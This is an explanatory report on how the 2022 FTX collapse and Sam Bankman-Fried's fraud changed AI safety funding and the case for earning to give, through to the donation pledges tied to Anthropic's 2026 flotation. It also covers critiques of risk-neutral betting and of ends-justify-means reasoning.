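# How the 2022 FTX collapse changed AI safety career advice and earning to give

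## Earning to give, Sam Bankman-Fried and the grants lost in 2022

Earning to give means taking a better-paid job to donate much of the extra income. People associate the idea mostly with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. The best-known person earning to give was Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019 and said he would give away almost everything he made. Part of the money went to AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. FTX and its grantmaking arm failed together in November 2022.

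FTX's collapse gave people planning a career in AI safety reasons both for and against earning to give. A major donor was gone, so money was scarcer and each additional donor mattered more. But Sam Bankman-Fried, whom career advisers had presented as a model for donors, had been running a fraud.

### What the term covers

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want their work to do good, became famous for the idea of earning to give. The current version of its guide, *Earning to give*, dates from after the FTX collapse and sets three conditions. The job must pay more than the person would otherwise earn, and the person must believe it is morally neutral or better. The person must give away a large part of their income, typically 20 to 50 percent of salary. The money must go to highly effective organisations that are short of funds. The guide's historical precedents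 include Friedrich Engels, who managed a textile business partly to support Karl Marx while Marx wrote *Das Kapital*.

The modern example of earning to give is Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer at Google who, with his wife Julia Wise, publicly pledged 30 percent of the family's income and often aimed for 50 percent. By December 2022 the couple had given away about $2 million over 13 years. 80,000 Hours compares his finances with those of a charity director who earns $65,000 and donates nothing. In the comparison, Kaufman earns $250,000, donates $125,000 and lives on the other $125,000. 80,000 Hours counts his work for Google as neutral and the director's work as very positive. Kaufman's donation could in principle pay the salaries of almost two such directors, while he would still live on about twice what either of them earned.

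80,000 Hours admits that this argument proves less than it seems to. The donation would fund two more directors only if two good candidates were waiting for a salary in a field Kaufman cares about, and there may have been none. The calculation also leaves out income tax, and the $65,000 figure is based on a 2012 pay survey in which about half the chief executives of medium-sized charities earned more than $75,000. Its biggest omission is an estimate of what a director achieves. A gifted director may be worth many times the salary, in which case someone with that gift would do more good by taking the job than by paying someone else to do it. Kaufman left Google in 2022 for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which is building a wastewater monitoring system to catch new pandemics early. He and Wise still donate, though much less, and they now expect most of their impact to come from their own work.

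A field is funding-constrained when extra money would achieve more than extra skilled people, and talent-constrained when the reverse is true. If a research group has three strong applicants and a budget for one, a donor who pays for the other two adds two researchers. If a group has two years' money in the bank and a post that has been empty since spring, a qualified applicant would help it much more than another donation. 80,000 Hours suggests that someone who could donate $30,000 a year ask an organisation whether it would rather have the money or hire them. The answer depends on the person's talents and on the state of the field, which can change within days.

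### Advice when money seemed plentiful

Shortly before the collapse, 80,000 Hours preferred direct work for most of its readers, because donors had pledged a great deal of money and people who could use it well were harder to find. Direct work means working on a problem oneself, for example as an AI safety researcher or policy analyst, instead of funding others. Earning to give remained an option, mainly for people who were unusually well suited to a high-paying career or had no good direct role open to them.

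In early 2022, Bankman-Fried hoped to be giving hundreds of millions to billions of dollars within a couple of years, and billions every year within five to ten. An engineer's $125,000 donation added very little by comparison, so Bankman-Fried's success at earning to give had weakened the case for everyone else to try it.

### From MIT to FTX

Bankman-Fried was a physics student at MIT when he met William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours and was then promoting earning to give. MacAskill says they met in 2012, while 80,000 Hours says it was 2013. After graduating, Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street, intending to donate what he earned, and in 2016 he took the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate 10 percent of his income. He then left Jane Street to start Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, and later FTX, an exchange where customers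 could trade cryptocurrencies with one another. By then he had moved from ordinary earning to give to the ambitious kind, which means trying to become extremely rich, usually by founding a company, in order to donate the fortune.

80,000 Hours featured Sam Bankman-Fried on its page about earning to give and interviewed him at length on its podcast in April 2022. It later said the interview had highlighted him as "a positive example of someone ambitiously pursuing a high-impact career". The host, Rob Wiblin, told listeners that Bankman-Fried, whom few people had heard of two years earlier, had by then committed more money than any other donor to effective altruism and to longtermist projects, which are meant to protect humanity's long-run future. Wiblin also listed his well-known habits of eating a vegan diet, living with roommates and sleeping on a beanbag at the office.

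Wiblin raised the possibility that Bankman-Fried might never give the money away. Bankman-Fried replied that he had given about $50 million to $100 million so far, and that people should check again in a year. Wiblin then offered the reassurance that Bankman-Fried wasn't tempted by fast cars and yachts. Bankman-Fried admitted that he liked nice apartments. 80,000 Hours also had financial ties to Bankman-Fried. He had donated to it early in his career, and FTX gave money to its umbrella group, Effective Ventures.

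Much of the conversation concerned risk. Bankman-Fried held that doing good has no diminishing returns, and that the world could absorb at least $100 billion before a donor ran out of useful things to fund. A donor should therefore aim for the largest expected sum and accept a high chance of failure. Wiblin supplied an illustration, a bet of $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing. The expected value is unchanged:

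0.5 × $20 billion + 0.5 × $0 = $10 billion

Wiblin said the bet would be madness for a private person, because a second $10 billion adds so little to one's life, but "not so crazy" for an altruist, whose second $10 billion might do about as much good as the first. Bankman-Fried agreed completely.

Bankman-Fried had founded FTX on the same logic. Alameda was already profitable, and he gave a new exchange only a 20 percent chance of succeeding, which still made him the most optimistic person in the firm. But he guessed that the biggest exchanges made a few billion dollars a year, so a 20 percent chance of matching them was worth perhaps $400 million a year in expectation. Even after lowering that figure to $100 million, he thought the project might be worth about a billion dollars, so he went ahead although he expected it to fail. When asked how likely he was to give away less than $1 billion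 in his lifetime, he said less than 10 percent.

### The fraud and the court case

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk reported on the ties between FTX and Alameda. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, but FTX no longer had the money. Bankman-Fried had moved billions of dollars of customers' money to Alameda while assuring customers, investors and regulators that the money was safe. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). The appeals court found that the money was spent on real estate, political contributions and investments.

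A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024. On appeal, he argued that Kaplan had wrongly excluded evidence that his investments were sound and that investors would eventually have got their money back. The appeals court rejected this argument on June 12, 2026. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that the fraud on customers was complete once he transferred their money to Alameda, however firmly he believed he might later return it.

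Katersky (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, reported that Bankman-Fried had applied for a presidential pardon that same week. In September 2026 he asked the US Supreme Court to review both his conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. The Court appears not to have ruled on that petition by early December, so the conviction and sentence stand.

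Customers have recovered more than most people expected in 2022, because the managers of the bankruptcy estate found missing assets and the cryptocurrency market rebounded. But as Fortune (2025) noted, the estate repaid customers based on cryptocurrency prices on November 11, 2022, so people who had held cryptocurrency on the exchange missed the rebound.

### What the Future Fund gave

Most of the FTX money for AI safety groups and researchers came through the FTX Future Fund, which opened in late February 2022 as part of the company's charitable foundation. At launch, it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could distribute as much as $1 billion. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to its first public update (FTX Future Fund, 2022).

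| Area | Grants and investments | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | $20 million | 15% |
| Effective altruism community | 61 | $34 million | 26% |
| Pandemics and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30 million | 23% |
| All other areas | 95 | $48 million | 36% |

AI received more grants than any other area but a modest share of the money, because the typical AI grant was small. Sixty of the 76 came through "regranting", in which the fund gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. The larger AI grants included $5 million to Ought to build Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model, and $1.5 million to Cornell University for Lionel Levine's group to work on the theory of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Many others went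 to people at the start of their careers. Andi Peng received $42,600 for alignment research, Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for research on AI safety, and more than twenty university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research and study, mainly in AI safety.

The fund had enough money in that first half-year. It had hoped its open call would attract founders from outside the field, but most of the interesting applications came from people already in it. More than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant. The field therefore looks talent-constrained, although many people wanted funding. The open call received over 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted 4 percent of them because its staff judged that few of the projects were worth funding.

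More than a thousand engineers would each have to give $125,000, as Kaufman did, to match in a year what the Future Fund committed in under four months. Matching the AI portion alone would take 160 engineers.

*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a news item of December 2022, cited a much larger figure, a *New York Times* count of more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of that, $500 million was an investment in Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and FTX could expect a return on it. When FTX failed, its stake passed to the bankruptcy estate, which sold it in March 2024 for more than $880 million.

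Without Anthropic, about $30 million remains, which matches the Future Fund's earmark for AI safety reported in the same item. The fund's own June figure of $20 million is consistent with this, since it kept making grants over the summer. So AI safety stood to lose tens of millions of dollars in 2022, far less than half a billion. The larger loss was money that people had expected in later years and had begun to plan around.

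### Unpaid grants and reclaimed money

The Future Fund's staff resigned on November 10, 2022, as FTX was failing. In their open letter, which Fortune (2022) quoted, they wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". The total is uncertain. In June the fund had about $25 million of further grants close to approval, and regrantors had used only $31 million of the more than $100 million set aside for them, so the grants pending that autumn could have been large. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023) summarised a Reuters report on researchers at leading universities who never received the funds they had been promised. Others were trying to repay their grants before a court could order them to.

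Grantees had reason to worry that they would have to return their money. When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, the managers of its estate can sue to recover certain payments from the two years before the filing, and sometimes from further back under state law, to share among the creditors. These recoveries, known as clawbacks, cover payments the company made to defraud its creditors and payments it made while insolvent without getting fair value in return. A supplier who sold FTX something at a fair price has a good defence, but a charity that accepted a gift has a much weaker one, even if it knew nothing of the fraud. The Future Fund opened less than nine months before the bankruptcy, so every grant it paid fell inside the two-year window, and a group that had already spent its grant on salaries could face a demand for money it no longer had.

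The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to align AI systems with human interests, had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier in 2022. It decided to return the money without waiting for a claim. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), the centre said that the money morally, if not legally, belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it would set the money aside until it could return it responsibly. In 2024 it paid the grant, less legal and administrative expenses, to the bankruptcy estate.

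The centre called its own case particularly straightforward because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It thought the moral question was harder for organisations that had already spent the money and were less likely to raise more, especially if they had spent it on projects they would never have started without FTX. A researcher living on a $40,000 grant was in a very different position from a centre with other backers.

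Larger recipients negotiated with the FTX estate. The American arm of Effective Ventures agreed to return all of the roughly $22.5 million it had received from FTX in 2022, and in exchange the estate gave up its claim to some smaller payments from 2018 and 2019. Groups that still needed money turned to the remaining donors, above all Open Philanthropy, the largest longtermist funder. It then had many more applicants than before.

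## The case for earning to give after the collapse, from scarce grants to AI-company wealth

### How Open Philanthropy raised its bar

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. On November 10, 2022, the day the Future Fund's staff resigned, it paused most new longtermist grants. The pause covered AI risk, pandemic preparedness and the growth of the effective altruism community. It kept its existing commitments and still made some urgent grants.

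Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, expected to raise the funding bar, the lowest value for money at which a funder will still make a grant. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Karnofsky (2022) explained that without FTX, Open Philanthropy would have many more projects to choose from and would have to fund a smaller share of them. Its capital had also shrunk that year, partly because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, had fallen. Meanwhile, the growing field was bringing in more good applications. So the bar would probably have risen somewhat even if FTX had survived.

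The pause ended around the turn of the year. By then, staff had ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with a number of grants from FTX-related funders. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, explained that one grant ranked above another if Open Philanthropy would choose it when it could make only one of the two. Staff sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately because the first million dollars may help a project much more than the next million.

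They then worked out how far down the list Open Philanthropy could afford to go. At a real return of 5 percent, a funder that spends about 8 percent of its starting capital each year runs out of money in 20 years, and one that spends about 5.5 percent runs out in 50. They set the bar so that spending could roughly double before reaching the 20-year pace. Karnofsky called the exercise messy and said it relied heavily on intuition.

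Take $100 of the grants Open Philanthropy had made over those 18 months. Under the new bar it would have funded $40 outright. It would have funded another $30 under certain conditions, for example if the grant took little time to investigate. The remaining $30 fell short. Karnofsky's best guess for the total was $55, which amounts to counting half of the conditional money:

$40 + ½ × $30 = $55

The other $45 had paid for work that Open Philanthropy thought worth funding, and Karnofsky made clear that these grants had not been bad.

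Suppose those hundred dollars are ranked from best use to worst, and an engineer has one more dollar to give. Under the old bar, Open Philanthropy funded all hundred uses, so the engineer could at best fund the 101st. Under the new bar, it funded only the first 55, so the engineer could fund the 56th. By Open Philanthropy's own ranking, the engineer's dollar now did more good. But the ranking gives only the order of the uses, so we can't tell from it whether the 56th was slightly better than the 101st or several times better.

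Open Philanthropy expected its longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects had lost their funding or never had any. The $45 was therefore not a cut in its budget. Much of the $45 may also have been the second or third million of a large grant, in which case a small donor would have been topping up a secure organisation.

Small donors in early 2023 had good reason to think that promising projects were going unfunded, but they had little help finding them. Readers of Karnofsky's announcement asked him to publish the ranking, partly so that other funders could fund what Open Philanthropy dropped, and the heads of several organisations offered to let him disclose their own results. Karnofsky had said he could give little public detail because the funding bar was defined by comparison with particular grants that only his staff knew well.

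### The revival of earning to give in 2023 and 2024

By a rough count of public grant records, more than a quarter of the money given to AI safety in 2022 came from the Future Fund, which no longer existed after the collapse. Its AI safety grants up to August came to about $32 million. Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which spends mainly the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $7 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, gave about $5 million.

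In *10 years of earning to give*, Gordon-Brown (2023) described a decade as a trader in London, during which he and his wife donated £1.5 million, or 46 percent of their joint gross income, while raising three children. He enjoyed trading, and he thought it was a mistake to compare a banker who donates with a doctor, as people usually do. He argued that among science graduates from elite universities, the realistic comparison is with a banker who doesn't donate.

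Gordon-Brown also said the earlier advice had led him to give less. He had heard that the field had plenty of money but was short of people, so he saved more to build the large buffer he wanted before considering direct work at less than half his pay. Around 2021, when people in the movement increasingly treated earning to give as odd, he was tempted to keep the money. He noticed the tone change in 2023, as organisations found they could not meet their funding needs. His case is better evidence about donors' motives than about AI safety, because about 95 percent of the couple's donations went to global poverty and to building the effective altruism community.

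Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made the most detailed case for donating to AI safety in a personal post first published in December 2024, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (Todd, 2025). He estimated that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, on Open Philanthropy's advice. Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several areas. These made up less than 5 percent of its annual grants, but the change was serious for the groups affected, which included Republican-leaning think tanks, researchers studying whether digital minds could be sentient, and organisations in the rationality community, a network of people interested in clear reasoning that overlaps with AI safety.

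Todd guessed that groups in the excluded or underfunded areas could get only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He had just helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and he estimated that these groups faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others did in that round. If so, $50,000 given to a group just below that bar would do as much good as $75,000 to $150,000 given to one just below the ordinary bar. The fund gave more than $19 million in the round, up from a planned $5 million to $15 million, and still left gaps.

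He saw a role for small donors even where Open Philanthropy was active. It had too few staff to examine every new organisation with a budget under $250,000, or every grant that had to be made within days. A donor who knew the people involved could fund the first year and let Open Philanthropy take over if the project went well. Each additional donor also gives some independence to an organisation that gets 80 percent of its money from one foundation.

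### Objections to the revival

Ordinary donors supply very little of the money for AI safety, and thousands of new pledgers could not have replaced FTX. Giving What We Can, the group behind the 10 percent pledge, had more than 8,000 members in 2023. Its members gave $22.7 million to all causes in 2021, of which perhaps $1 million went to AI safety. Open Philanthropy alone gave AI safety about 70 times as much in 2022.

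Some supporters of earning to give accepted this and concluded that the movement needed more company founders. One proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, argued that people had learned the wrong lessons from Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, who both became rich very young. The median founder of a billion-dollar company is 34 when starting it. The proposal therefore recommended that graduates first work at a growing start-up, and that the movement support founders who bind themselves to donate most of their shares. The binding commitment adds a safeguard to ambitious earning to give, since Bankman-Fried had made no such commitment.

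A critic of the proposal had drawn the opposite lesson from FTX, arguing that the movement should stop chasing venture capital and great fortunes and look for people dedicated enough to work for very little. A student volunteering for an effective altruism organisation disagreed, saying that good co-founders on earlier projects had left for consulting and similar jobs because charity work paid them far less than they were worth. The student could work unpaid only while at university.

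Low pay would reduce salary costs at most. Todd pointed out that the computing budget of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, was growing very fast. Lower salaries would not make computing cheaper. Money can also relieve a shortage of people. MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers under mentors, could have used more funding to take on more fellows, although Todd expected each additional place to be worth somewhat less. It is harder to get experienced mentors by spending more, so a field can be short of both money for trainees and senior people.

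### The expected money from AI companies

Todd had added that new donors were arriving and that the worst funding gaps would probably shrink within a couple of years. By late 2025, people expected far more money. In the talk *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), the head of Manifund, a nonprofit funding platform, estimated that AI safety spending was in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year and predicted that billions in Anthropic and OpenAI shares would soon be available for it. Many early Anthropic employees had ties to effective altruism.

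In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, the former Google engineer who had usually given half his income, was considering giving more than that and drawing on his savings. He imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from other donors that year and $10 million the next, once Anthropic's staff could sell shares. A donor with $200,000 could split it evenly between the years or give it all at once:

| | First year | Second year |
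|---|---|---|
| Split evenly | $1.1 million | $10.1 million |
| All at once | $1.2 million | $10 million |

Moving the second $100,000 forward raises the charity's first-year budget by 9 percent and lowers its second-year budget by 1 percent. Kaufman knew from his own work on pandemic monitoring that projects take time to grow, so early money could also prepare an organisation to spend the later money well. He regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it.

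The argument depends on large funders failing to plan ahead. If Coefficient Giving also expects the new money, it can spend more now and less later until a dollar does about as much good now as later, and then Kaufman gains nothing by giving sooner. This has partly happened. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, quoted Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, as saying it wanted to "spend faster in response to these trends".

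Others doubted that the money would come, because few people under 40 have given away millions after a sudden windfall, and many who intend to be generous find reasons to keep the money. Kaufman himself acknowledged that Anthropic might fail, that employees might wait years to sell, or that they might prefer other causes. The first two risks now look much smaller, since Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. A prediction market had put the median date for going public at June 2027, and the valuation under discussion had been about $300 billion.

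Kaufman's arithmetic is an argument against earning to give for someone choosing a career. A person with savings in 2025 could donate before the new AI-company money arrived, but a student who entered finance that year would have the most to donate in the 2030s, when another $100,000 might add very little to the field's budget. If the AI-company money arrives as promised and reaches AI safety, that student would usually do more good by learning to do safety work or to choose among grants.

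### What Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged

Much of the wealth is still inaccessible. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three channels, and the table shows their value at the flotation price of $83 a share.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable announced |
| Employees' pledged shares and Anthropic's match | $66 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
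| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The Public Benefit Fund, a company wholly owned by Anthropic, holds 846.8 million Anthropic shares. Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The employees' figure is an estimate by TechCrunch, a technology news site. About half the staff take part, and Anthropic adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer employees. Many employees put their shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing anything on to a charity.

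The founders' figure is easy to check. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, each of the seven holds about 240 million shares, and they have promised 80 percent:

7 × 240 million × $83 × 0.8 ≈ $112 billion

This is the largest and least certain sum in the table. Anthropic's share prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force, and the founders have not decided on the timing, amounts or recipients.

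Nobody knows how much of this will reach AI safety. Charities working on global health and animal welfare have also taken an interest in the employees Pollard described. Anthropic's own recent commitments include $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs. But even a small share would change the field. One percent of the employees' channel is $660 million, about nine times what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2022.

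There is a shortage of people who can spend such sums well. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, long an obvious place for individuals to donate to AI safety, have decided to close it. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of them wrote that many other grantmakers now work in the area and that funders are asking how to deploy billions of dollars from AI company employees. The manager doubted that more time assessing applications would help most. Fewer people can notice important work that others overlook and act on it quickly, the manager argued, and they seldom develop that ability by making grants full time. This favours direct work, including for people who hope to advise donors later.

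### Work that may still lack money

Some projects cannot easily take the new money. Todd noted that foundations may not contribute to political campaigns. Much of the pledged Anthropic stock is set to go to tax-deductible charities, which face the same restriction. People who donate from a taxed salary do not face it, so they may have an advantage over a billionaire's foundation here.

Other work is legal but difficult to fund. *Closing the LTFF*, written by a manager of the fund, reports that grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy and advocacy took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal or reputational risks for the fund's parent charity. Over time, the manager began to take these difficulties into account when deciding which grants to consider. The funding gap is smaller than it was in 2024 because a new platform, Lightcone Commons, accepts many such applicants.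 It expects to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, from funders including Tallinn and Moskovitz.

Anthropic already funds advocacy it agrees with. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and used the announcement to support tighter export controls on advanced chips. Groups that want to halt the development of advanced AI, or that criticise Anthropic itself, have less reason to expect funding. Anthropic's employees are free to donate to them, but these groups' campaigns could lower the value of the employees' remaining shares. For a donor who thinks those groups are right, the case for earning to give is about as strong as it was in 2023.

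### Dependence on one company's shares

Every sum in the table depends on Anthropic's share price. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at the private share price of late October, less than a month before the flotation raised the pledge's value to $112 billion. The shares then fell from $97.17 at the close of their first day of trading to $87.64 at the close two trading days later. Canelakes calculated that the Public Benefit Fund and the employees' channel together lost $12 billion in value between the first day's trading and that later close.

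The resemblance to 2022 is limited. Anthropic is a listed company that sells widely used products, and its donors own shares in it, whereas Bankman-Fried was taking his customers' deposits. But a grantee that hires staff because it expects a gift is at risk in either case, since a fall in the share price can eliminate the gift even if no one has done wrong. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity that funds research on wild animal welfare, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and he sees a large role for midsize donors.

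Coefficient Giving offers only partial protection, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. A steep fall in Anthropic's shares could therefore reduce what both the field's largest established funder and its expected new donors can give. Donors whose income doesn't depend on AI would then be much more valuable to the field.

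## Did earning to give lead to the fraud? The critics and the replies

Each donor became more useful as money grew scarcer, but the fraud raised the possibility that earning to give was dangerous advice. On November 15, 2022, four days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Hoffower (2022) suggested in *Sam Bankman-Fried was an effective altruism evangelist* that Bankman-Fried's altruism might have caused his downfall. Critics have since made four charges: that career advice put him in finance, that treating donations as the goal excused harmful means, that indifference to risk led him to make reckless bets, and that his charitable image helped hide the fraud.

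### The move into finance

In a passage reprinted in Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022), the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel wrote that having lunch with MacAskill as a student changed the course of Bankman-Fried's life. Émile Torres, a former member of the movement, went further in *Fraud, Lies, Exploitation and Eugenic Fantasies* (2023), writing that Bankman-Fried probably wouldn't be in prison without that conversation.

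When Bankman-Fried met MacAskill, he had already been active on an online forum about utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best total consequences, and had joined discussions there about earning to give. MacAskill recalled this in an interview with Greenberg (2024), *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF/FTX scandal*. Bankman-Fried said in 2021 that he had asked animal welfare groups whether they would prefer his time or his money, and joked that they chose the money because he wasn't very good at leaflets. The journalist David Z. Morris quotes this in *"Earn to Give" and the Ethics of Mediocrity*, but still thinks MacAskill's pitch hit Bankman-Fried "like a bolt of lightning".

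In November 2022, an anonymous member of the effective altruism movement wrote a long review of the movement's part in the crime, published after Sam Bankman-Fried's sentencing as *To what extent and how did EA indirectly contribute to financial crime*. The reviewer thought a student as good at mathematics as Bankman-Fried might have gone into finance anyway, but accepted that the movement shared some moral responsibility for setting him on that path. The advice to earn to give probably did influence his choice of career.

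It is much harder to show that earning to give led to the fraud. Jeff Kaufman at Google and Gordon-Brown in London also took well-paid jobs and gave away large sums, but neither controlled other people's deposits, and a Google engineer would have little chance of stealing $8 billion. The anonymous reviewer considered the main contributing factor to be the lack of regulation of cryptocurrency exchanges, which gave Bankman-Fried the means and the opportunity.

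MacAskill measures what people achieve by comparing the results of their actions with what would have happened anyway, so a donor who pays for enough bed nets gets credit for saving a life. In *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, the Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar (2024) argued that, by the same measure, people must take responsibility for bad results as well as good ones. He concluded that if MacAskill talked Bankman-Fried into finance, MacAskill should be demanding to go to prison with him.

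This fails as an argument about blame. A teacher who recommends medicine to a student isn't guilty if the student later poisons a patient, because the teacher had no way of knowing. But Wenar is right that an organisation which counts its former advisees' donations as part of its impact has to count their victims' losses too. joshcmorrison (2023), writing from inside the movement, did so in *If EA Community-Building Could Be Net-Negative, What Follows*. The post judged that FTX would probably not have existed without effective altruist institutions, and concluded that, given about $8 billion of damage, recruiting people to the movement could plausibly have done more harm than good.

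### Donations as an excuse for harm

Samuel also asked whether Bankman-Fried had reasoned that giving away his fortune would do enough good to justify the risk to customers, a question quoted in Common Dreams' *Has FTX Debacle Discredited Effective Altruism* (2022). Dorf on Law's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the thread that runs from effective altruism to libertarianism* (2023) answered yes. It described him as a sincere altruist who broke the law to have more to give, and argued that the two were compatible because the movement's ethics let ends justify means.

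The early case for earning to give offers some support for this. Torres points out that MacAskill defended taking a lucrative job even at what he called an "immoral organization", such as a petrochemical company. The usual argument was that someone else would otherwise take the job, do the same harm and donate nothing. Even if that argument works for a petrochemical company, it doesn't extend to FTX, because nobody else would have taken the customers' deposits if Bankman-Fried hadn't.

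MacAskill replied within days of the collapse in *A personal statement on FTX*. He wrote that the movement had stressed honesty and respect for common-sense moral limits for years, and he listed earlier warnings, including passages in his own book, in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and in an essay by Holden Karnofsky on the dangers of maximising. The anonymous reviewer added 80,000 Hours' career advice to the list but found few explicit warnings never to commit a crime, presumably because everyone thought this was too obvious to say.

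The movement also had no agreed rule against letting ends justify means. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired it, maintained in *Has FTX Collapse Discredited Effective Altruism* (2022) that the end sometimes does justify the means. Someone who read all these writers would have learned that fraud is almost always a terrible way to do good, but not that it is forbidden.

The British philosopher Kathleen Stock revived the charge in *Effective Altruism's big payday* (2026), published in the week of Anthropic's flotation. She thinks utilitarians easily convince themselves that whatever benefits them also benefits everyone. She writes that people have already used earning to give to justify mansions and luxury vegan restaurants as ways to attract more rich donors. Her source is Torres's article, so she adds no independent evidence. The building Torres discusses most is Wytham Abbey,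 an estate near Oxford that the charity Effective Ventures bought in 2022 for $18.5 million. Torres shows how someone could defend the price by imagining a small chance that a visitor becomes a trillionaire and donates 99 percent of the money, but the figures in that defence are Torres's own. Because the buyer was a charity, the case bears more on how people spend donations than on how donors earn them.

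Dylan Matthews, another Vox journalist, blamed the collapse on "profound philosophical errors" in *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022). In a passage quoted by Chappell (2022), in *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"*, he wrote that he didn't think the problem was earning to give, billionaires' money or longtermism as such. He blamed an immature and short-sighted culture that had enabled Bankman-Fried and Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda.

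### The 51 percent bet

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Bankman-Fried had in effect recommended that donors be risk-neutral, which means valuing a gamble only by its average outcome. To see where this leads, suppose a donor with $1 billion can stake all of it on a bet that doubles the money 51 percent of the time and otherwise loses everything. The average result of one bet is

0.51 × $2 billion + 0.49 × $0 = $1.02 billion

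This is 2 percent more than the donor started with, so a risk-neutral donor takes the bet, and takes the next one for the same reason. After *n* bets the average fortune is 1.02ⁿ billion dollars, but the chance of having anything left is 0.51ⁿ.

| Number of bets | Average fortune | Chance of having anything left | Fortune if every bet wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.02 billion | 51% | $2 billion |
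| 5 | $1.10 billion | 3.5% | $32 billion |
| 10 | $1.22 billion | 1 in 840 | $1 trillion |
| 20 | $1.49 billion | 1 in 706,000 | $1,049 trillion |

The average rises because it includes a tiny chance of an enormous fortune, but almost everyone who follows the policy ends up with nothing. A more cautious gambler would use the Kelly criterion, a standard rule for sizing repeated bets, and stake only 2 percent of the fortune each time at these odds. The gambler would never go broke, but the average fortune would grow by only 0.04 percent per bet, so a strictly risk-neutral donor would reject the rule.

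The policy also makes sense only if the last dollar does as much good as the first. Seven straight wins would give this donor $128 billion, and Bankman-Fried's minimum estimate of what the world could put to good use was $100 billion. At some point beyond that, another doubling would no longer double the good, and a 51 percent chance of winning would no longer justify the bet.

The economist Tyler Cowen put a more extreme version to Bankman-Fried in 2022, with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would play, and keep playing double or nothing, as long as the worlds did not interact. When Cowen objected that this would end in nonexistence, he answered that it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence. Wenar uses the game to show how Bankman-Fried thought, and argues that calculating expected value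 leaves a lot of room for self-deception, because the person who wants to take the bet is usually the one estimating the odds.

Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk showed in business as well as in thought experiments. A group of senior staff quit Alameda in 2018. MacAskill told Greenberg that the staff had called Bankman-Fried reckless and complained that he wanted to double down when he could have accepted a lower return. His views on risk therefore plausibly helped create the losses he later covered with customers' money.

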